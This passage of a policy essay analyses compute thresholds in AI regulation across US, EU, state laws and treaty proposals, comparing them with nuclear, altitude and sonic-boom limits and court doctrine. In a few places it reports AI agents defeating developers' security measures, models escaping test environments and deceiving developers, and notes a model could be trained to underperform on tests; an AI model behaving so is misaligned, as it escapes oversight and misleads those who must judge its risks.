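| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
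| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the model secure | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26, if training also cost over $100 million | A safety protocol, yearly audits and the means to shut the model down | A state agency, every year from 2027 |
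| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Published safety information and incident reports, with further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The legislature |

### Two lines drawn around GPT-4

President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The order gives no reason for 10^26. Its figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical criteria. Three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), a proposal for safety standards and licensing, had mentioned the same number, but only as an example of an amount of compute above which a model might have dangerous abilities.

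Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the cutoff was five times as high. Developers therefore had no reports to file on their existing general-purpose models, but the government would learn about the next generation during training.

The European Union agreed on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls training compute one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do and says the initial threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. In questions and answers published that month, the European Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It added that extra duties for the developers of such models were reasonable because nobody yet understood the models' capabilities well enough.

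So both governments were considering much the same models. The EU set its threshold at half of GPT-4's compute because it wanted to cover the leading models immediately, while the US set its threshold at five times GPT-4's compute, which excluded them. Both numbers were fitted to data on how much compute developers had used, but nobody had measured how much compute makes a model dangerous. In the terms used earlier, they are conventional thresholds, with a list of existing models narrowing the choice. Both are exact powers of ten, which is further evidence that they are conventional, since a calculation or measurement would be unlikely to produce such a round number in both cases.

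The American order's figure for biology had a different relation to existing models. A few months before the order, Chinese researchers had published xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is six times the biological cutoff. The order therefore set its general line above the largest existing model and its biological line below one. The thousandfold gap between the two lines also suggests that the drafters thought the danger of an operation depends heavily on the data behind it.

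A third figure in the order applied to hardware. Owners had to report any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at that speed, a cluster would reach the general cutoff in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

The cluster threshold of 10^20 at least has a traceable connection to the model threshold of 10^26, although the order explains neither. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, it kept both figures but raised the network speed that counted as linking chips into one cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

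### Correcting mistakes in Europe

The accuracy of the European threshold matters less because the AI Act provides ways to correct it in individual cases. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, autonomy and number of users. The Act sets a round number for one of these criteria too, presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

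The Commission can also change the threshold itself by a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers granted in the original law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. This is much quicker than passing a new law. But at the rates in the previous sections, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of three or more during even a year of preparation.

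The Commission has had to choose more numbers to apply the first one. Its 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of extra training. A fraction has an advantage over a fixed total because a small change to a huge model may use more compute than training a small one from scratch. But no experiment shows that a model becomes a different one at a third rather than a quarter or a half.

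### California bargains over coverage

California's first attempt, SB 1047, took its number from the federal order. The version that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any later model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well. The second test was meant to keep the threshold from going out of date, and it amounted to using effective compute with a fixed reference year. But a developer could not have been sure before training whether its model would meet that test, and the legislature removed it.

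It added a cost test instead, so that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The two tests were close to each other. At the rate in the European Commission's worked example for H100 chips, 10^26 operations take about 57 million chip-hours, and the bill would have reached both limits together at a price of

$100 million / 57 million ≈ $1.76 per chip-hour.

If the price halved, $100 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would no longer cover models trained with between 10^26 operations and that figure. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the bill's final text, which would have raised the dollar amount each year with inflation. Because computing usually gets cheaper, the inflation adjustment would have made that loss of coverage worse.

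A state agency could have corrected this. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that, subject to a new board's approval. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he warned of "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), informed the next bill. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, the researchers agreed with Newsom that size alone was not enough and wanted lawmakers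 to also consider risk evaluations and a model's effects once people use it. They were still willing to use compute as a first filter.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the compute threshold of 10^26, and the bargaining was over other provisions. In July, an analysis for the California Assembly described an amendment that added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening small startups. By September the test had risen to $500 million, which a later Assembly analysis lists among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Another change limited the bill to models above the compute threshold. The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

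Two of those concessions matter more now than they did at the time. McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so restricting the law to models above that line excludes them, even though Anthropic is one of the companies the law was meant to cover. And without the Attorney General's power, only the legislature can correct the number. The Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations, which the Governor of California's announcement of the law (2025) presents as the way to keep it current.

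The lawmakers knew that their compute threshold might miss some dangerous models. In a finding in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. A month after the signing, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By outside estimates, only a few models were above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The Carnegie Endowment expected the other major laboratories to cross it soon. That forecast has turned out to be wrong for most of Anthropic's models, apparently because better methods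 made larger training runs unnecessary.

The rules for counting also differ from the advice of Heim and Koessler, who would count pretraining alone. The law firm Davis Polk, in *California governor signs Transparency Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, explains that SB 53 adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original training run. A model can therefore cross the line late:

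Pretraining takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the finished model but would not have covered it after pretraining.

This makes the count more complete, but it means an official can't determine a model's status from its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

### New York, Illinois and a ballot measure

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, again with thresholds of 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million. The act dealt with distillation more directly than California had. A model distilled from one above the line also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million, so nobody had to decide how much of the original model's compute to attribute to the distilled one. Models distilled for less would still not be covered, and the regulator would have to find out that distillation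 had taken place. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Illinois has since enacted a law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the states' activity with a federal policy of removing rules that might slow American companies in their race with China. The states were filling a gap in federal regulation, and using California's law as a model spared the other two from designing their own.

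The repeated appearance of 10^26 is weak evidence in its favour, because lawmakers copied the figure rather than each studying the risks and arriving at it independently. It went from a federal stopgap into a state bill and then into a state law, which others adapted. None of the later versions lowered the figure to allow for better methods.

A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, also uses the 10^26 FLOP threshold but relies on it less. It lists training above that amount as one sign that a company is large, along with a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. A commission could adjust the compute figure. The financial tests would help cover a startup that has raised billions but has little revenue. California's $500 million revenue test puts such a company in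 the lighter category, however large its models are.

There is a good argument for the state laws even though their number was copied. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may be too late if they wait, so California makes the companies that know the most disclose what they know and gives officials the means to check it. For that purpose, the cutoff only has to pick out the right companies and models. But a law that misses most of a leading developer's models in a year does this badly, and *Trust but Verify* treats the choice of which companies to cover as something California still has to get right.

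### California's review of 2026

In September 2026, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that worked alone or together to defeat their developers' security measures. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations and refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

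SB 53 is poorly suited to incidents like these for two reasons. First, developers have to report critical safety incidents only for models above 10^26 operations, so an escape by a smaller model doesn't count. Second, even above that threshold, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. There is a separate category for models that deceive their developers outside a test. A model that broke into a company's server during an evaluation and hurt nobody would probably fall outside the definition whatever its size. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more models but leave this gap, so the definition of an incident needs to change as well.

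The review recommends that the state expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing throughout training and use, and allow officials to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of these headline recommendations sets a new compute threshold. If the baseline applied to everyone, developers could no longer escape it by training efficiently. But a two-person startup would then face duties designed for the largest companies, unless the standards vary with risk. The governor's summary also refers to independent oversight of "powerful" models. The legislature would have to define that word, and compute would be one of the easiest ways to do so.

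Another recommendation is to create a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would apply to the process itself, while a training compute threshold can at best identify models that might be capable of it. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

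A California bill backed by Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News in *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent experts would verify the laboratories' monthly safety reports.

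A share is a very different quantity from a total. It has no units, like the ratio r in the theory of self-reinforcing research, and it applies to the activity that the theory is about. But a fixed share doesn't hold the speed of that activity constant. Take an invented cap of 20%:

A laboratory with 100,000 chips may use 20,000 of them. A year later, it has 200,000 chips and methods three times as efficient. It may then use 40,000 chips, which do as much work as 120,000 would with the old methods.

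The same cap now permits six times as much research as it once did. Quarterly revisions could offset this if officials know how fast methods are improving, which outside researchers have struggled to measure. Officials would also have to decide which experiments count as self-improvement when people and models both contribute to them.

### Anthropic's lower line

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that rules for large developers cover their models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish's warning that a 10^26 cutoff could miss capable models supports the change. The change would also put more of Anthropic's own models under the rules, so the company can't be accused of choosing a threshold that exempts them.

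David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that rules meant for those models would also cover much weaker ones, and that the cost would fall hardest on smaller firms and independent developers. Large laboratories can spread compliance costs over far more revenue, so a rule could protect them from competition even if its purpose is safety.

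The economic part of this is generally sound. Tests, audits and reports cost a roughly fixed amount per model, and a training run at 10^25 FLOP is no longer very expensive. It takes about 5.7 million H100 hours at the Commission's conversion rate, or roughly $11 million at $2 an hour. A startup could afford that after one good round of investment, but might struggle to pay for a compliance department too.

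The proposal covers only large developers. If the law defines them by revenue, as California does, a startup that trains a model at 10^25 FLOP is exempt until its revenue passes the limit. Sacks's objection is then mainly a reason to choose the size test carefully. It would be much stronger against a law that used 10^25 FLOP alone, or against California's idea of baseline standards for every developer.

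His comparison with the leading models is weaker. Some models may well have used 10^27 FLOP, but by McCandlish's account several that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. A regulator who defined leading models by 10^27 FLOP would have missed them. The distance between a cutoff and the largest training run also doesn't show whether the cutoff is too low. That depends on what models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can do, and the Claude models in that range suggest that they can do a great deal.

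Even so, Anthropic's number has no derivation either. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 is a response to evidence that strong models have appeared below the old one, just as the EU responded to GPT-4. If methods keep improving, strong models will appear below the new threshold too, and people will argue about whether to lower it to 10^24.

### Why proposed bans differ a thousandfold

Existing laws set their thresholds at two neighbouring powers of ten. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals for international bans and found a wider range, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The highest is 1,000 times the lowest, while training compute grew only about 65-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

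At the strict end, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval from 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues would stop training at 10^25. At the permissive end, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and a limit of 10^20 operations per second for running a model.

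Improvements in methods can't account for much of the difference, because all three proposals date from 2025. At the rates Scher estimates, one year's progress would justify lowering a cap by a factor of about 16, or perhaps 60 at the extreme.

Their aims explain more. Aguirre's cap was above the largest training runs known at the time, so developers could have kept their existing models and trained somewhat larger ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress at once and prevent it from resuming in secret. Their cap is below the compute of models that already existed, which leaves a margin for better methods. The size of that margin depends on the rate of improvement:

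Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers could match a model that now needs 10^27 FLOP after 6.3 years if methods improve threefold a year, after 3 years if they improve tenfold, and after 2.5 years if they improve sixteenfold.

Someone who expects safety research to take a decade would therefore find even the strict cap too high, unless the treaty also slowed research into better methods. A higher cap could be acceptable to those who want a pause of a year or two.

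Enforcement also helps to explain the low numbers. The draft treaty would let people keep small groups of chips without monitoring, up to the equivalent of 16 H100s. At the Commission's conversion rate, a group at that limit performs about 2.8 × 10^19 operations an hour. It would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days, but would take about four years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. Unusually, one can calculate how these limits on training and hardware fit together, but the calculation doesn't show whether a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous.

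Differing aims still leave much of the spread unexplained. Scher and colleagues and Aguirre would all forbid large training runs to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they had a derived critical amount of compute, they could state how far below it they wanted to stay and argue about that margin. Without one, each cap combines a guess about where the danger begins with a choice of margin, and readers can't tell from the numbers alone how much each contributes to the difference.

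## Physical limits in other laws, and cutoffs that nobody derived

Some laws outside AI take their numbers partly from physics, but officials still had to add a good deal themselves, and those additions cause most of the disputes.

### Nuclear material

Fissile material has a critical point, where the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons absorbed or lost reaches 1 and a chain reaction sustains itself. That ratio depends on the material's shape and surroundings as well as its weight.

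Two sets of rules still use weights. Section 70.24 of the American nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Criticality accident requirements*) requires anyone licensed to hold more than a listed amount of nuclear material to install alarms that sound if a chain reaction starts by accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian material to weapons, plans its inspections around "significant quantities".

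| Material | US alarm rule | IAEA significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 450 g | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 520 g | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235, more enriched | 700 g | 25 kg (enrichment of 20% or more) |
| Uranium-235, less enriched | 1,500 g (enrichment of 4% or less) | 75 kg (enrichment below 20%) |

The two figures for plutonium differ by a factor of 18. The alarm protects workers in a building from an accident, while the inspectors check whether a country has taken material away. Physics matters to both rules, but each rule's purpose determines which physical question is relevant.

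The alarm rule has to work for material in almost any form, so it sets low amounts, and it halves them for sites where large pieces of graphite, heavy water or beryllium may be present. The rule therefore also covered many sites where an accident was hardly possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criticality Accident Requirements* (1997) called the rule "overly broad". Power plants had applied for many exemptions, and the commission's staff kept granting them because the chance of an accidental chain reaction was negligible.

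The agency then let power plants either keep the alarms or meet a list of conditions based on the neutron ratio itself. For racks of fresh fuel, for example, the ratio calculated for the highest permitted enrichment and flooding with pure water must not exceed 0.95, with 95% probability and 95% confidence. The limit of 1 comes from physics, but the 0.05 margin below it and the two 95% figures are policy choices.

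This was possible because a fuel rack has a known shape and contents. Fuel factories handle uranium in many forms, so the agency kept the rule for them in grams. A legislature that wanted to replace compute with a better measure would need an equivalent of the rack calculation, and theories of learning don't yet provide one.

The IAEA's quantities contain more judgement. The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing, and the agency warns in its glossary against confusing it with a critical mass. The uranium figures have not changed since 1980. The significant quantity of uranium-235 changes threefold at 20% enrichment, though uranium enriched to 19% is physically much like uranium enriched to 21%.

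Some specialists think the quantities are too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kilograms, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is already short of money, so any change leads to a political dispute among the countries that fund it. Moore wants the agency to keep checking whether the present figures leave a gap. Other critics think the figures are too strict for some materials and too loose for others.

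So even where a critical point exists, a regulator's budget can be part of the reason a legal limit stays where it is. The same would probably be true of a derived compute threshold, because someone would have to choose the safety margin, and a larger margin would mean more models to inspect.

### Where space begins

The Kármán line, at an altitude of 100 kilometres, is a commonly used boundary between the atmosphere and space. It is named after the engineer Theodore von Kármán, who compared staying up by lift with staying up by orbiting. An aeroplane must fly faster in thinner air to get enough lift, and at some altitude the speed it needs would keep it in orbit without any lift.

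The altitude where this happens follows from a short calculation. Lift is about ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape. The square of orbital speed is gr, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and r the distance from the Earth's centre. Setting lift equal to the weight mg cancels g and leaves

ρ = 2m / (SCr).

For a craft with a mass of 60 kilograms per square metre of SC, the critical density is about 1.9 × 10^-5 kilograms per cubic metre, the density of air at about 80 kilometres. For air to have the critical density at 100 kilometres instead, the craft would need a mass of less than 2 kilograms per square metre of SC.

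The calculation depends on the design of the craft, so it fails the condition that ingenuity can't change the number. But the effect is small, because the air at these heights becomes about ten times thinner every 13 kilometres. A craft with a tenth of the weight per unit of wing area would therefore raise the boundary by only about 13 kilometres, whereas a training method ten times as efficient cuts a compute requirement to a tenth.

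The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell argued in *The edge of space* (2018) that the boundary of space should be 80 kilometres, give or take about 10. He used both theory and the orbits of real satellites. Satellites on elongated orbits can dip to 100 kilometres and survive for a long time, but one that dips below about 80 is unlikely to complete another orbit.

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which keeps aviation records, and Denmark's space law still use the round figure of 100 kilometres. American agencies award astronaut status from 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. Passengers on Virgin Galactic's flights, which peaked between 80 and 90 kilometres, have therefore been to space by the American definition but not by the 100-kilometre one.

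The 20-kilometre difference between the two definitions of where space begins has little practical effect, which is probably why nobody has had to settle it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 doesn't specify an altitude. The difference would matter if a country wanted to shoot down anything below the line or tax everything above it.

### The speed of sound

Mach 1, the speed of sound in the surrounding air, is an exact physical boundary. An aircraft that exceeds it produces shock waves, which merge into a sonic boom. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1 over land without special permission.

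The trouble is that people on the ground object to the boom and not to the speed. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second in air near the ground, but only about 295 in the colder air where airliners cruise. An aircraft at Mach 1.1 at that height is moving at

1.1 × 295 ≈ 325 metres per second,

which is faster than sound around the aircraft but slower than sound near the ground. As its shock waves descend into warmer air, they bend upwards, and in the right weather they never reach the surface. Pilots can use this effect, called Mach cutoff, up to about Mach 1.15 in calm standard conditions.

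The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew in 1973 that speed was a stand-in for sonic boom. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency said then that it did not mean to prohibit supersonic speed as such. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and existing technology could not monitor or control booms well enough. The FAA banned the speed instead, which eliminated the boom and gave it a rule that anyone could check.

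In June 2026 the FAA proposed to repeal the ban and let operators fly at any speed if they showed, by measurement, modelling or other means, that the boom's pressure at the surface would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly twenty times as strong. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the FAA based this standard largely on collected data and manufacturers' statements.

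The FAA would thus replace a number from physics with one that has no derivation. This would improve the law because the new number applies to what people care about, and the exactness of Mach 1 never helped with that.

The same history also supports the people who wrote the old rule. They had no way to measure the harm, so they regulated a quantity they could measure and left room for special flights that might show a better way. The better rule, though, took 53 years to arrive. Compute plays a similar role in AI law, because officials can count it but lack a reliable measure of danger. But testing a model's abilities is much less dependable than measuring a sonic boom with a microphone on the ground.

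### What courts require of a number

Judges have long dealt with cutoffs that nobody derived. In *Louisville Gas v. Coleman* (1928), the US Supreme Court considered a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages that exempted those running for less than five years. The gas company asked why five years should make a difference. The majority agreed with the company that the distinction violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

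Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, although each passes gradually into the other. Any line looks arbitrary if one ignores the need for a line somewhere. Since there is "no mathematical or logical way of fixing it precisely", he thought courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

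Holmes lost that case, but American courts now treat most economic legislation much as he recommended. Under rational-basis review, a court upholds a distinction if it can think of a legitimate purpose that the distinction might reasonably serve. The legislature doesn't need to have stated the purpose or gathered evidence for it.

*Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976) shows how much imprecision this allows. Massachusetts made its state police officers retire at fifty. Robert Murgia was in excellent health and could still do the job. The Supreme Court upheld the law because fitness declines with age on average, even though testing each officer would have been more accurate. Compute is a stand-in for danger in the same way that age was for fitness, and a developer with a harmless model above 10^26 FLOP would be in Murgia's position. (Laws that burden free speech face stricter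 review, which developers might invoke against a duty to publish safety information.)

Government agencies have to justify their choices more fully than legislatures do. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required them to consider the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. A federal appeals court had already taken a similar approach to numbers in *WJG Telephone v. FCC* (1982). It said that an agency may not pluck a number out of thin air, but it accepted informed judgement where the agency had to draw a line somewhere.

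A numerical limit can also lose its justification. The Federal Communications Commission once barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's pay-television subscribers. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the same appeals court struck down the limit because the agency had not properly accounted for competition from satellite television. A compute threshold set by an agency could be challenged on the same grounds if the agency ignored several years of improvements in training methods.

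If a legislature writes 10^26 into a statute, courts will hardly question the number, but only another statute can change it. If it lets an agency set the number, the agency can move faster but must defend each figure with evidence. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that Congress could reduce the delay by letting an agency put a new threshold into effect before taking public comments. The agency would still have to give reasons.

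European courts ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, goes no further than necessary, and avoids imposing burdens out of proportion to its benefits. For complex technical choices, the Court of Justice gives the EU's legislature wide discretion and strikes down only measures that are manifestly inappropriate, but the legislature must still use objective criteria.

*Arcelor* (2008) is a close parallel. A steel company complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but not chemicals. The Court accepted that adding around 34,000 chemical installations would have overburdened a new scheme that covered about 10,000 installations. It found the difference acceptable for a first stage and expected the legislature to review it at reasonable intervals. A developer challenging the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would face similar arguments. The rule is also easier to defend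 because developers have the right to show that a model poses no systemic risk.

Both legal systems require a reason for having a line and some reason for its approximate place, but neither requires a derivation. Agencies must explain more than legislatures. A threshold can meet these low standards and still be poor policy.

### Compute as a first filter

The best policy argument for compute thresholds is that they are a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler compare them with rules that classify vehicles by weight, buildings by height and businesses by revenue. Similarly, whale watchers must keep a set distance from the animals. None of these numbers measures danger exactly, but people can use each one to check whether a rule applies to them before anything has gone wrong.

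The main advantage of a compute threshold is that both the developer and the regulator can know before training whether a model will cross it. A model's abilities become known only after training, and its number of users only after release. A duty to protect a model from theft during training needs a trigger that can be applied before training begins.

The count also takes little effort to make, and it is hard to lower without making a given model worse. A developer could try to hide a large training run by splitting it among cloud providers. Heim and Koessler reply that if the next generation needs ten times the compute of the last, the developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below a threshold set just above existing models. Their reply assumes that each generation needs that much more compute, but recent Claude models didn't.

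Finally, a high threshold spares universities and most startups, which can't afford runs that large. This advantage shrinks as chips get cheaper, and a run at the European threshold now costs roughly $11 million.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists several obstacles to testing every model directly, which would seem more accurate than using a compute threshold. There is no standard set of tests, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Regulators need deep access to a model to check a developer's findings. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. A compute threshold applies to a large model even if nobody has thought of the right test yet.

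Cost is the other obstacle. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that requiring developers to test every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups and waste thousands of tests on models that obviously pose no risk. It recommends first using compute to determine which models developers must test, then basing any restrictions only on the results.

An invented example shows what such a filter saves. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them are dangerous, and reliable tests cost $1 million per model:

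Testing all 1,000 models costs $1 billion and finds all ten dangerous ones. Testing only the 50 models above a compute threshold costs $50 million and finds nine of them.

Finding the tenth dangerous model therefore costs an extra $950 million. If better training methods let four more dangerous models fall below the line, the filter would find only five of the ten. The same $950 million would find the other five, at $190 million each. The filter would still save money, but it would be much worse at finding dangerous models.

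In 2024, Transformer argued that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and it proposed a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would have fitted the proposal at the time, would have missed it. Transformer suggested also covering models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. This remedy, which Transformer admitted was a fudge, gives up some of the certainty that made compute attractive.

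External checking is also weaker in practice than in principle. Inspectors could check a developer's figure against the chip-hours that cloud companies record when they sell computing time. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute, and both have relied on what developers say.

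### The critics

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute predicts risk too poorly even to sort models. Better data, instruction tuning and extra reasoning at inference all change what a model can do, and a count of training compute misses much of this. She also points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over a higher or lower figure, and the drafting history supports her.

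Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than twenty times as many parameters. But parameters are only half of the compute calculation. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon:

Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Falcon 180B, this is 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. For Llama-3 8B, it is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

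The gap in compute was therefore about fivefold. That still supports Hooker's point, but compute is a better guide than the comparison of sizes suggests.

She also argues that the thresholds are misplaced. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these problems already appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one. Governments with few technical staff to spare were guarding against harms they had not clearly described.

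van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, gives a concrete case of harm from a simple system. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-profiling algorithm to look for benefits fraud, with dual nationality among its inputs. It needed only modest computing power. It wrongly flagged many families, and the results included unjust debts, children separated from their parents, and suicides.

No compute threshold, however low, would have caught that algorithm. Defenders answer that compute thresholds were never meant to catch such systems. Heim and Koessler say that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, and the EU's AI Act separately regulates sensitive uses, such as decisions about benefits. This is a good answer where such rules exist, but if a compute threshold is a government's only AI law, the Dutch case is a fair criticism of that government's priorities.

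Narrow scientific models are harder to dismiss, because they bear on the catastrophic risks the thresholds are supposed to address. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions a small drug-discovery model that researchers switched from avoiding toxic molecules to looking for them. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The article accepts that models in some fields need so little compute that a threshold isn't practical.

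Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentile would never go out of date as a fixed number does, and it would always select the most advanced models, which suits a duty to report. But it would cover the top 5% even in a year when every model was harmless, and exempt the other 95% even if many of them were dangerous. Developers also couldn't be sure of the threshold until their competitors had released their models, unless the regulator used the previous year's figures.

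In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept many of the difficulties she raises but think she misunderstands what the thresholds do, since existing laws mostly use them to trigger reports and tests. That answers the objection that compute is a crude measure of risk, but it doesn't fully answer her point about where to set the threshold. A filter set too high, which she calls "decorative", selects nothing useful.

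In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball objects to the incentives that compute thresholds create, comparing compute with the size of a bank. American law regulates large banks more strictly, but banks still want to grow, so the rule is tied to something banks already want more of. Compute is a cost that AI companies already want to reduce for the same result, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

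Defenders of compute thresholds can say that developers already want to save compute, so the law adds little pressure to do so. Heim and Koessler also distinguish gradual improvements in efficiency from deliberate evasion. That distinction matters for judging a developer's honesty, but in either case the regulator doesn't see a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Ball then argues that if legislators raise the threshold as the frontier advances, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it alone, it will come to cover much of the industry as chips get cheaper. He thinks the first option achieves little because the largest companies already take safety seriously, and the second costs too much. He prefers applying existing law and developing voluntary testing standards.

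His first claim looks weaker now that the largest companies have had dozens of models break out of test environments. Seeing what those companies are doing is useful even if smaller ones follow later, because it gives governments time to prepare. Ball himself would keep reporting requirements at the frontier. On the second half of the dilemma, Heim and Koessler agree that it isn't obvious whether a threshold should move up or down. Better methods are a reason to lower it, but it could rise if models above it prove harmless or if society's defenses improve.

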